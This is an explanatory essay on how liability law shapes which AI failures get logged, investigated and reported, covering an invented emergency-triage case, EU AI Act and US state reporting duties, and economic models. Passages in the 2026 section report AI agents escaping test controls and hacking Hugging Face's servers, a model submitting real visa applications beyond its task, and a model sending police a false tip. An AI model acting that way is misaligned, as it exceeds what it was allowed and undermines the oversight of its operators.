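# How legal liability shapes which AI failures get recorded, investigated and shared

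## How AI failures become records, and who can be held liable for them

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. When an AI system contributes to an injury, the injured person may sue the company that built it, the organisation that deployed it or the individual who acted on its output, and the outcome often depends on what each of them knew. Much of that knowledge is recorded in logs, e-mails and internal reports. Engineers, regulators and other users of the same system also need those documents to prevent the failure from happening again. Long before AI, hospitals and airlines faced the question of whether the threat of a lawsuit makes people write such things down or avoid doing so.

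### A triage case

In an invented case, a hospital licenses an AI tool that rates how urgently patients in its emergency department need a doctor. A 58-year-old woman arrives with nausea and an aching jaw. The tool rates her low priority, the nurse on duty accepts the rating, and after three hours in the waiting room she has a heart attack. She survives with permanent heart damage.

AI triage tools are in use and can help nurses, but they also make mistakes. Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, reports that the institute is extending an AI voice agent to all eight of its North Carolina sites, after a pilot cut the share of calls going straight to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. Cheng (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)*, summarises a study in which nurses with an AI aid identified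 critical patients more accurately. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found that the share of cases rated too low ranged from 2% in one study to 17.2% in another, though the studies did not all define the error alike. None of the studies reported a serious adverse event attributable to the AI. This is probably due in part to real safety, since one team reviewed 21 critical assessments and found no harm to patient safety, but it may also be due in part to the difficulty of tracing a bad outcome to an AI rating.

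In the invented case, no single party has all the information a useful incident report needs. *From model failure to system harm* lists that information as the product version, the input, the output, the user's response and what followed. The developer, the company that built the tool, knows how it performed in testing, which patients it handles badly and whether other hospitals have complained. The hospital, as the deployer, knows which version it was running, how it had set the tool up and what happened to the woman afterwards. The nurse, as the user, knows how the woman looked and her own reasons for accepting the rating. She may know very little about the tool. Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, describe nurses who have to work untested AI tools into their shifts with no guidance on who is responsible for an error.

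The woman could sue the developer, the hospital and the nurse. She could allege that the developer designed the tool badly, tested it inadequately or failed to warn of known weaknesses, which are the grounds that *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* lists for surgical AI. She could allege that the hospital chose or supervised the tool carelessly, and she could also hold it liable for the nurse's mistakes, because employers are liable for their employees' negligence at work. The law firm Clyde & Co explains in *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) that under English law a public hospital trust also owes patients a duty of care it cannot delegate, so it is unlikely to escape liability by blaming a defective tool. She could allege that the nurse was negligent because a competent nurse who saw the patient in person would have overruled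 the tool.

In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, physicians followed heart-screening software that wrongly classed a young adult with a family history of heart defects as normal, and the patient died weeks later. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, report that the court let the claim against the physicians go to trial but dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the software licence gave physicians the final decision. Black, in *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, suggests that developers could lower their litigation risk by stating clearly in marketing and training material that a tool only supplements medical judgement. There is still little case law. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and found 51 decisions worth analysing on physical injury from software of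 any kind, few of them about AI in medicine.

### From event to public knowledge

Before anyone outside the hospital can learn from the heart attack, somebody has to notice that the tool failed, log the failure, investigate its cause and share the result. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) divides a failure's route to a public database into six steps: detection, attribution to AI, recording, disclosure, capture by the database and fit with its scope. Investigation is not one of them, because a database can include a newspaper story even if nobody has found the cause.

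The first loss happens when staff don't recognize that the AI failed. They see a patient having a heart attack, and nothing on her chart shows that she waited because of the rating. AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care* reports a survey of 124 quality, safety, risk and compliance leaders by ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, which could count only the errors someone had noticed. Nearly a third of respondents had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% reported an error that reached a patient or affected care.

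The best numbers for the later steps concern hospital harm in general. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) asked hospitals how they had handled harm events that its own reviewers had found among Medicare patients. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports the main result, and Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives the breakdown. Of 266 events, 49% were missing from the hospitals' reporting and surveillance systems, and the inspectors could not tell whether another 16% were missing. Staff most often left events out because they did not consider them harm. Of the 94 events that were in the systems, the inspectors had enough information on 48 to check whether the hospital had investigated. Hospitals had investigated 17 of those, and 11 of the investigations led to some change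 in practice.

Hospitals also shared few of the 94 events with outside bodies. Federal or state rules required them to report 15, but HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that they had reported five. They voluntarily reported seven of the other 79.

An earlier review, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, found that incident reporting systems captured only 14% of patient harm. The later review also counted other kinds of surveillance, which may explain some of the apparent improvement.

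Hardly any of the reasons hospitals gave concerned lawsuits. They said the harm was not preventable, that it was a known complication, or that they already knew the cause and had fixed it. A hospital is unlikely to tell a federal inspector that it feared being sued, so these answers do not rule out liability as a reason. Still, they suggest that much harm would go unrecorded even if hospitals could not be sued.

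AI makes each of these steps harder. If the developer updates the triage tool the following week and the hospital never recorded the old version, nobody can rerun the case. For this reason, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) urges hospitals to document the exact model version and software package. The hospital usually cannot examine the model's internals, and the developer may never see the patient's chart. News of the failure then tends to spread through the press or not at all. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, notes that incident databases rely on media coverage and so miss incidents that go unreported. One such database, the AI Incident Database, holds the text of a 2026 Scientific American article on nurses' distrust of hospital algorithms, including a widely used sepsis predictor. In August 2026, ECRI began asking clinicians to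 report AI errors and near misses directly.

Near misses are the failures most likely to go unrecorded. In the triage case, the nurse might have seen that the woman was grey and sweating, ignored the rating and fetched a doctor. The tool would have failed in the same way, but there would be no injury, no complaint and nothing in the chart for a reviewer to find. Only the nurse would know, and with a full waiting room she may not have time to report it. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and under 1% caused major harm, and an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harm events. Legal duties to report mostly apply to serious harm, and nobody can sue over an injury that did not happen. But a written record of a near miss can be used against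 the hospital later, as proof that it had a warning.

### Who pays, and on what proof

Most claims over AI harm will probably be for negligence. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person in that position and so caused her injury. Under strict liability, the defendant must pay even if it took all due care (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*). In product cases, the plaintiff usually still has to prove a defect, and some American product rules resemble negligence in practice.

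It is also unclear whether software counts as a product. American courts have mostly held that it does not unless it comes inside a physical object, and Clyde & Co read the current English statute in much the same way. A European Union directive that takes effect in December 2026 will make it easier to bring claims over defective commercial AI software, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. In the same article, the law professor Ryan Calo doubts that American courts will impose strict liability on AI makers, at least while judges see AI as socially useful.

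Which records matter depends partly on whether the rule is negligence or strict liability, an effect economists have modelled formally. A negligence trial examines what the hospital or developer knew and did, so their internal records provide nearly all the evidence. Under strict liability, plaintiffs don't have to prove that the developer was careless, but they still need evidence of a defect. Mello and Guha found that plaintiffs struggle to provide this, because courts want to know how and why the software went wrong and will not accept the error itself as proof.

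Contracts can then change who pays. In an indemnity clause, one party agrees to cover another's losses. Mello and Guha suggest that hospitals negotiate for developers to pay when the model's output is wrong, while the hospital pays for misuse or poor deployment. The clause does not limit whom the patient can sue, but it gives both parties a financial stake in the investigation, since the hospital saves money if the model caused the harm and the developer saves money if a nurse did. Developers may also refuse the risk outright. Clyde & Co, in *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026), expects some to exclude liability for a customer's particular use. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes the resulting "squeezed middle" of firms that cannot pass their customers' claims on to their suppliers.

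Liability insurance covers damages and usually the cost of lawyers. It also gives insurers an interest in the records of a failure. They want early notice of anything that could become a claim, and their policies commonly forbid the policyholder to admit fault without the insurer's consent.

### Discovery and privilege

A lawsuit lets each side demand the other's documents, in a stage American lawyers call discovery. In US federal courts, each side can request any relevant material that is not privileged, if the request is proportionate to the case. The woman's lawyer would ask for the hospital's incident reports and e-mails about the triage tool, the developer's test results and complaints from other customers.

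Suppose that in March a senior nurse e-mails her manager to get the tool fixed, writing that it keeps under-rating women with heart symptoms and that this is the third case in a month. If the heart attack happens in June, her e-mail becomes the plaintiff's best exhibit, because it shows that the hospital knew of the danger and kept using the tool. A vaguer e-mail would do less damage in court but would also be less likely to get the tool fixed.

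Privilege keeps some documents out of discovery, chiefly confidential exchanges with a lawyer about legal advice and material that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. It does not protect the underlying facts, as the US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). A report whose main purpose is safety may get no protection unless a special statute covers it. In the English case *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979), a collision had killed a railway employee, and the Board's officers wrote an internal report, partly to learn from the accident and partly to brief the Board's solicitor. The employee's widow sued and asked for the report. The House of Lords ordered the Board to hand it over because preparing for litigation had not been the report's dominant purpose.

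A firm can respond by having its lawyers commission the next investigation. It then has a reason to keep the findings private, because sharing a privileged report with other hospitals or a public database usually forfeits the privilege.

Destroying records also carries legal risk. Parties that expect a lawsuit must preserve relevant documents, and a court may assume the worst about a party that kept or produced no records (an "adverse inference"). Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In American courts, however, the inference mostly applies to records that someone lost or destroyed, so a manager who never asks for a written report runs less risk.

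### Liability, reporting duties and penalties

If the hospital is liable to the woman, it pays her damages. A statute may separately require the hospital or the developer to report the event to a regulator, even if nobody was careless and she never sues. If they don't report it, the regulator may fine them, but the fine doesn't compensate anyone.

Any of these can exist without the others. Mengesha and colleagues describe current AI reporting mandates as narrow and fragmented, so most AI harms can lead to a lawsuit even though no one was required to report them. A reporting duty can also go largely unmet, as the hospitals' five reports out of fifteen show. Wei and Heim observe that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and punishment, because people who expect a fine do not volunteer information. When a legislature creates a reporting duty, a fine and a right to sue in one act, a later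 rise in reports does not by itself show which of them caused it.

### Two rival claims

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that liability suppresses records because they incriminate the people who keep them. It says insurers and policyholders sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers and bury forensic findings that could be evidence of negligence. Its evidence comes from cyber insurance. The paper predicts the same pattern for AI but has not observed it there.

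The opposing claim is that liability produces records. Firms that must pay for harm have a reason to find out what causes it, and a firm that expects to defend itself needs proof that it took care. The law firm Clyde & Co therefore advises clinicians to record why they used an AI tool, what prompt they gave it and why they agreed with the output, and it tells defendants to preserve audit trails. Its advice does not show how many clinicians keep such records. Lawsuits also add to the public record by forcing firms to disclose documents that would otherwise have stayed internal.

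If liability suppresses records of AI failures, shielding people from lawsuits should bring more reports and franker ones, especially of near misses. If liability produces records, the same shield should leave firms with less reason to test and monitor, and court files should contain failures that were never reported to any voluntary system. Liability could also suppress some documents and produce others. A hospital afraid of being sued might log every version number and prompt, but make sure nobody writes an e-mail noting that a failure has happened for the third time in a month.

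## What current AI law requires developers, deployers and users to record and report

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, will soon require developers to build automatic logging into systems it classes as high-risk. Developers and deployers, such as hospitals, will both have to keep the logs. A new EU Product Liability Directive lets an injured person ask a court to order the developer to disclose evidence. American law requires much less. California and New York require incident reports only from frontier developers, the companies that train the largest AI models, and no federal law imposes a general duty to report.

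The table lists the main duties. Some of the laws in it keep incident reports from the public, but none makes them privileged in a lawsuit.

| Law | Records | Who reports, and after what | Deadline | Who sees the report | Use in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developer and deployer keep automatic logs for at least six months | Developer, after a serious incident; deployer alerts the developer and regulators | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread breaches | National regulator or the EU's AI Office, then the Commission | No bar |
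| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Developer documents serious incidents | Developer, after a serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national regulators | No bar |
| EU Product Liability Directive | No new duty | Nobody; a court orders disclosure after a plausible claim | Court decides | Claimant and court | This is its purpose |
| California SB 53 | No incident log | Frontier developer, after a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State emergency office; exempt from public records law | No bar |
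| New York RAISE Act | No incident log | Frontier developer, after a critical safety incident | 72 hours, from January 2027 | State regulator; exempt from public records law | No bar |

### Logs and incident reports under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage, so the tool in the invented case would qualify. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can spot risks and monitor how it performs. The article lists minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, including who verified each match, but none for triage. A developer could probably comply with a log that shows the patient's symptoms and the low rating but not whether the nurse questioned it.

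Articles 19 and 26 require developers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If the tool runs on the developer's servers, the hospital may control no logs at all. Six months may also be too short. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that an attack planted gradually in an AI agent may be discovered only after the logs have been deleted. An injured patient may also take years to sue. The developer must keep its technical documentation for ten years, but that covers the tool's design and doesn't record what it told a nurse on a particular afternoon. Some deployers may struggle to meet even the six-month minimum. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover a given AI system or that anyone knows how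 to retrieve its logs.

Article 73 covers serious incidents, which are events in which a system directly or indirectly causes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the developer must report as soon as it finds a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than the deadlines in the table, which run from the day the developer, or where applicable the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. The first report can be incomplete. The developer must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis. Otherwise, an update the following week could make the triage case impossible to rerun.

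The hospital has to act first, though. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer (here, the hospital) that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the developer, and then the importer or distributor and the regulator. The duty doesn't cover incidents that nobody identifies. It also requires the hospital to send its first account of the failure to the company it may later fight with over who pays.

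If the triage tool counts as a medical device, Article 73 of the AI Act requires the developer to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The heart attack falls under the separate reporting system for medical devices.

Very few of these duties apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the logging and deployer duties because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. The regulation did not postpone Article 73, which Pustozerova and colleagues accordingly date from 2 August 2026, but it did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The Act will cover high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design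 later changes significantly. Read literally, these changes leave Article 73 in force but applicable to hardly any systems until December 2027. A triage tool launched this year and never redesigned could stay outside these duties permanently, unless its developer intended it for public authorities, in which case the deadline is August 2030.

The official guidance is late too. The Commission was supposed to issue it by August 2025 and published a draft that September. Latvia's central bank still listed it as a draft after the 2026 amendments.

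Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots and AI agents, already have a separate duty under Article 55 to track, document and report serious incidents. Those who sign a voluntary code of practice also commit to reporting within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, and to keeping the documentation for at least five years.

Reports under the Act go to regulators, with no general duty to publish them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning and holding developers accountable among the aims of the reporting duty. Wei and Heim's observation that few systems manage both learning and punishment applies here, because the regulator that receives a candid report can also fine the company that wrote it. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, can use information it collects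 through its investigative powers only for the purposes of the Act. Incident reports reach the Office under a different article, so this restriction may not cover them. Either way, a plaintiff could ask the developer for its own copy.

### Disclosure and presumptions under the Product Liability Directive

In many European countries, plaintiffs have nothing like American discovery. Directive 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, gives them a limited version of it for products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI, except for free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Liability is strict, so the woman in the triage case would only have to show that a defect in the tool injured her, and Articles 9 and 10 help her do so:

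1. She sues the developer and presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. Her chart, with the low rating and the three-hour wait, might be enough together with a cardiologist's opinion.
2. At her request, the court orders the developer to disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present technical material in a form that she and the judge can follow. If the developer shows that it needs her evidence to defend itself, she must disclose too.
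3. If the developer fails to disclose, the court presumes that the tool was defective.
4. She still has to prove her injury and its cause. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
5. The developer can rebut each presumption with evidence of its own.

She could also establish the presumption of defect by showing that the tool obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use or breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. The directive's preamble mentions products that lack legally required logging equipment. Once Article 12 applies, a developer that ignores it would therefore risk a fine and a presumption of defect in court.

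Even with full disclosure, a court may not know why a model gave a particular rating. Article 10, which has no American equivalent, addresses this by requiring the court to presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but faces excessive difficulty proving it, especially because of technical complexity.

This could encourage or discourage record-keeping. Developers gain a reason to keep good logs, since they will need evidence to rebut a presumption. But the penalty for non-disclosure applies only to evidence the developer has, so a company that never investigated a complaint has no findings to disclose. A company that lawfully deleted its logs after six months probably avoids the penalty too, although courts have yet to rule on this. The directive gives claimants three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and whom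 to sue, so the logs can easily be gone before a claim is filed.

A hospital that only uses the tool is not normally liable under the directive, so a court cannot use Article 9 to order it to disclose its e-mails. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have allowed this. Under its Article 3, a court could have ordered the developer or deployer of a high-risk system to disclose and preserve evidence about it. A claimant could have requested disclosure before suing if the developer or deployer had already refused to provide the evidence. If a defendant disobeyed an order, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached its duty of care. Article 4 of the proposal would also have made it easier to link a deployer's carelessness, such as ignoring the instructions or failing to monitor the tool, to the AI's output.

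The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Access to the hospital's records now depends on each country's rules of evidence. The senior nurse's e-mail about the third case in a month might be easy to obtain in one member state and nearly impossible in another.

### State and federal law in the United States

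California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The statute recognises four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
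- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

All but the last require actual harm. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* reports that legislators weakened the provision on hacking, so companies must report hacking only when someone suffers physical harm. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that legislators also dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert law enforcement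 or another public safety authority within 24 hours.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The public will instead get an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027. The exemption is much weaker protection than privilege, because a plaintiff can still ask the developer for a report in discovery, even though a journalist cannot get it from the state. *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, puts the maximum penalty at $1 million, which only the state attorney general can seek. Injured people gain no new right to sue, but employees gain the right to sue employers that retaliate against them for reporting dangers. This gives engineers a way to pass on information that their company would prefer to keep quiet.

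From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours, and it also exempts them from public records law. The bill the legislature first passed covered events that had only the potential to cause serious harm, but New York later amended it, largely adopting California's definitions. The shorter deadline will therefore speed up reports of the worst events without adding many reports of lesser ones. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

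*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no US federal law that generally requires developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. Other rules apply to particular consequences. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. Regulators of cars and medical devices have their own reporting rules. A developer may have no clear duty to tell anyone about alarming behaviour it sees in testing if there is no data breach, injured customer or effect on investors.

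### How the duties worked in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped their controls during a cybersecurity test, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face's servers. Pho (2026) reports in the Mission Local article *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that a state emergency official told a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. That is consistent with the law's definitions. Nobody died or suffered bodily injury, and there was no sign of a billion dollars in damage. The clause on deception comes closest to covering the incident, but it requires a model to deceive its own developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

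Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, notes in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that OpenAI did notify EU authorities of the event. California, OpenAI's home state, did not require a report. GovAI also points out that EU rules require neither an independent investigation nor that developers routinely share the lessons with competitors. The investigations that followed were voluntary and limited, and although they found concrete lessons, they left important questions open. The attorneys general's request that OpenAI preserve its documents may have done more to secure the evidence than SB 53 did.

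Most of what the public knows about such events comes from outside the reporting regimes. GovAI credits this information to independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the firms those companies' agents broke into. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites one government evaluator, the UK AI Security Institute, which published an account of 19 unsanctioned actions by agents across ten test runs.

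Anthropic also reported incidents involving its own models. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice version of a government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form and used it to submit 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The State Department processed none of them. In another case, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and the police complained about the delay.

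The Philadelphia case shows a weakness in most reporting deadlines, which start when someone discovers the incident. If California's 15-day limit had applied, Anthropic would probably have met it, even though more than two months had passed since the tip. Only better monitoring would have shortened the rest of the delay, and SB 53 sets no standard for how quickly a developer must notice what its models have done.

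In October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded by telling developers to report any incident with their models at once and to repair the damage quickly. It put a defence official in charge of designing a process for this. Congress had passed no general reporting law by mid-September, when Merken and Scarcella surveyed the rules, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that refused.

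Three federal agencies, including the standards body NIST, then published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. These cover any significant uninstructed action that breaks through an operator's controls, even if it affects nobody outside the company. The Hugging Face break-in and the visa applications both seem to qualify. The agencies ask developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and write an after-action report. They also set up channels for sharing near misses.

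This list is far more useful to both engineers and plaintiffs than anything in the state laws. Hoefer notes that a candid report may show what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which a plaintiff or prosecutor also wants to establish. A developer that follows the guidance fully will create evidence that a less careful competitor does not have. Safe harbour proposals are meant to address this problem, but the existing state laws offer only the public records exemption.

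### Whose knowledge the laws leave out

The frontier laws require developers to report information about their largest models. They impose no reporting duty on the hospitals, banks and other organisations that use those models, and they would not cover the triage tool unless its developer also trained a frontier model. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and found that reporting duties there mostly fall instead on deployers, platforms and other firms that regulators already supervise. Only 22% of the provisions they examined, which also covered related matters such as risk assessment, were in binding law.

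The EU will eventually require the developer to report and investigate incidents and the hospital to monitor the system and pass on what it finds, but neither will have to question the nurse who used it. Article 26 of the AI Act requires the hospital to assign competent people to oversee a high-risk system, but doesn't require a record of why they accepted or rejected its output. Individual users have no reporting duty under the AI Act, SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Anyone may complain to a regulator under the AI Act, and California accepts reports from the public, though only of critical safety incidents. A nurse is unlikely to use either route for a bad triage rating.

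Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 with the AI Act, which found that neither law requires developers to report near misses or provides a way to add up related incidents when each is too small to qualify for reporting on its own. If the nurse overrules the triage tool in time, the log might show a low priority followed by prompt treatment, but it would not show what the nurse saw that the tool had missed.

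## What economic models predict about liability and record-keeping

Current law leaves developers and deployers to decide whether to record most near misses and whether to investigate most complaints. A firm that doesn't have to keep a record will keep one if it saves more money than it costs, including what the firm could lose if a plaintiff uses the record against it. Economists have modelled parts of this decision since the early 1990s. Most of their models assume that courts reach the right result whatever records the firm has kept, so they leave out the risk of a firm losing its case because of a record it kept.

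### One firm and one log

Suppose a developer's product injures ten people a year, each injury does $1 million of damage, and everyone injured sues for negligence. Without a log, plaintiffs can rarely show what went wrong, so they win only 20% of cases and the developer expects to pay $2 million a year. A log would cost $100,000 and cut injuries to seven by helping engineers fix some of the causes. But plaintiffs could obtain the log in discovery and would then win half their cases. The developer would expect to pay $3.5 million in damages plus the cost of the log, so it doesn't keep one.

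For society the log is a bargain, since $0.1 million would prevent $3 million of harm. The firm sees it differently because it pays for only a fifth of the harm it does now and would pay for half of what remained. It keeps a log only if

*n*₁ × *w*₁ × *D* + *c* < *n*₀ × *w*₀ × *D*

where *n* is the number of injuries, *w* the share of cases that plaintiffs win, *D* the damages per injury and *c* the cost of the log. The subscript 1 means with a log and 0 means without. With these figures, the log pays only if the plaintiffs' win rate stays below about 27%.

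The table changes one rule at a time.

| Rule | Win rate without log | Win rate with log | Firm's cost without log | Firm's cost with log | What injured people receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, plaintiffs can obtain the log | 20% | 50% | $2.0m | $3.6m | $2.0m for ten injuries |
| Negligence, a statute shields the log | 20% | 20% | $2.0m | $1.5m | $1.4m for seven |
| Negligence with an adverse inference | 60% | 50% | $6.0m | $3.6m | $3.5m for seven |
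| Strict liability | 80% | 80% | $8.0m | $5.7m | $5.6m for seven |

All three changes lead the firm to keep the log, and each prevents three injuries, but they differ in who bears the cost of the other seven. The shield costs the firm the least and leaves injured people worst off, since they recover a fifth of their losses. It also keeps the log out of court, so other firms can learn from it only if the firm chooses to share it.

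The adverse inference has a different weakness, since it works only if courts can tell a good log from a poor one. Suppose the firm keeps a log of times and version numbers that satisfies the court but helps neither engineers nor plaintiffs. It would still injure ten people and lose 20% of cases, at a total cost of $2.1 million, compared with $3.6 million if it kept a useful log.

Under strict liability, the firm keeps a log because plaintiffs are equally likely to win with or without it. Their exact win rate, 80% here, hardly matters, because a log that doesn't affect the outcome in court pays for itself at any win rate above about 3%. But if plaintiffs need the log to prove a defect, they could still win 20% of cases without it and 50% with it, and strict liability would change nothing. The EU's presumption of defect can narrow the gap between those two rates.

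The example leaves out legal fees and settlements. It also assumes that everyone sues. If only half did, all the damages would halve and the firm would still make the same four choices.

### Investigating a risk and disclosing it

A log helps a firm learn about failures, but it can also serve as evidence. In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, Shavell (1992) considers only how firms learn about risk. He finds that, without insurance, strict liability gives firms the socially optimal incentive to find out how dangerous their activities are, because a firm that pays for all the harm it causes also gains all the savings from better precautions.

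Under negligence, ignorance is a defence if the court judges a firm by what it knew. If the court considers what a careful firm would have found out, failing to investigate is itself careless. This second standard is harder to apply because the court has to decide which tests the firm should have run and what they would have shown.

Outsiders, such as other firms with similar products, can still learn more from a negligence trial than from a strict liability trial. To decide whether a defendant was careless, a court has to consider how likely the harm was and which precautions were reasonable. A strict liability judgment may establish only that a product was defective and hurt someone.

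Firms also have to decide whether to tell customers what they find. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that don't know how risky their products are but can pay to find out. In the model, customers cannot tell a firm that never tested its product from one that tested it and kept the result secret.

For example, in a hypothetical market without liability, half of all products are safe. A firm earns $10 million if customers know its product is safe, $2 million if they know it is dangerous and $5 million if they know nobody has tested it.

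1. If the law requires disclosure, a firm that tests earns $10 million or $2 million, which averages $6 million. A firm that doesn't test earns $5 million. The test is worth $1 million to the firm.
2. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm with a bad result keeps quiet. Customers suspect this and buy less from every silent firm, so that each earns, say, $4 million.
3. A firm that tests now earns $10 million or $4 million, which averages $7 million. A firm that doesn't test earns $4 million, so the test is worth $3 million.

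A firm whose test would cost $2 million would therefore run it only if it could hide a bad result. Mandatory disclosure makes firms reveal more of what they know but gives them less reason to investigate. Polinsky and Shavell show that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, and they found no simple way to tell which. Mandatory disclosure would clearly be better if a government could also dictate exactly what firms must find out, but regulators rarely know enough to do that. American rules, for instance, require makers to test bicycle brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

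The same trade-off exists under negligence, because firms in the model always take due care and so never pay damages. It disappears under strict liability, because customers know they will be fully compensated. They therefore don't care about the risk, and firms lose no sales by disclosing it. If users can take precautions, a strictly liable firm even gains by disclosing risks. For example, a developer that had to pay for every missed heart attack would want nurses to know that its triage tool underestimates the risk for women with jaw pain.

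In this model, a firm that discloses loses customers but is never sued, so the model leaves out the effect that stopped the firm in the log example. It also assumes that the state can find out whether a firm has tested its product, by subpoena if necessary. A regulator that doesn't know which evaluations an AI developer has run could not enforce mandatory disclosure this way.

The case for letting firms keep quiet also depends on whether the extra testing is worth its cost. An earlier model, in Shavell (1994), *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, suggests it may not be. In that model, which leaves out liability for harm, people spend too much on acquiring information when disclosure is voluntary, and society does better if sellers have to disclose what they know.

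### Lower penalties for those who report

A regulator can encourage firms to report their own violations by lowering the fine for those that do. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, calculated that a firm that reports itself should pay the full penalty multiplied by the chance that the regulator would have caught it. If a developer faces a 20% chance of a $500,000 fine, its expected fine is $100,000, and it will report if reporting costs no more than that. The developer has as much reason as before to avoid causing harm, and the regulator saves the cost of investigating. A developer that dislikes risk also gains, because it swaps an uncertain fine for a certain one.

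The discount for self-reporting should shrink as investigators gather more evidence. Kaplow and Shavell thought that, in practice, discounts were often too small to make reporting worthwhile. They also noted that some people don't realise they have broken a rule, while others know they are unlikely to be caught.

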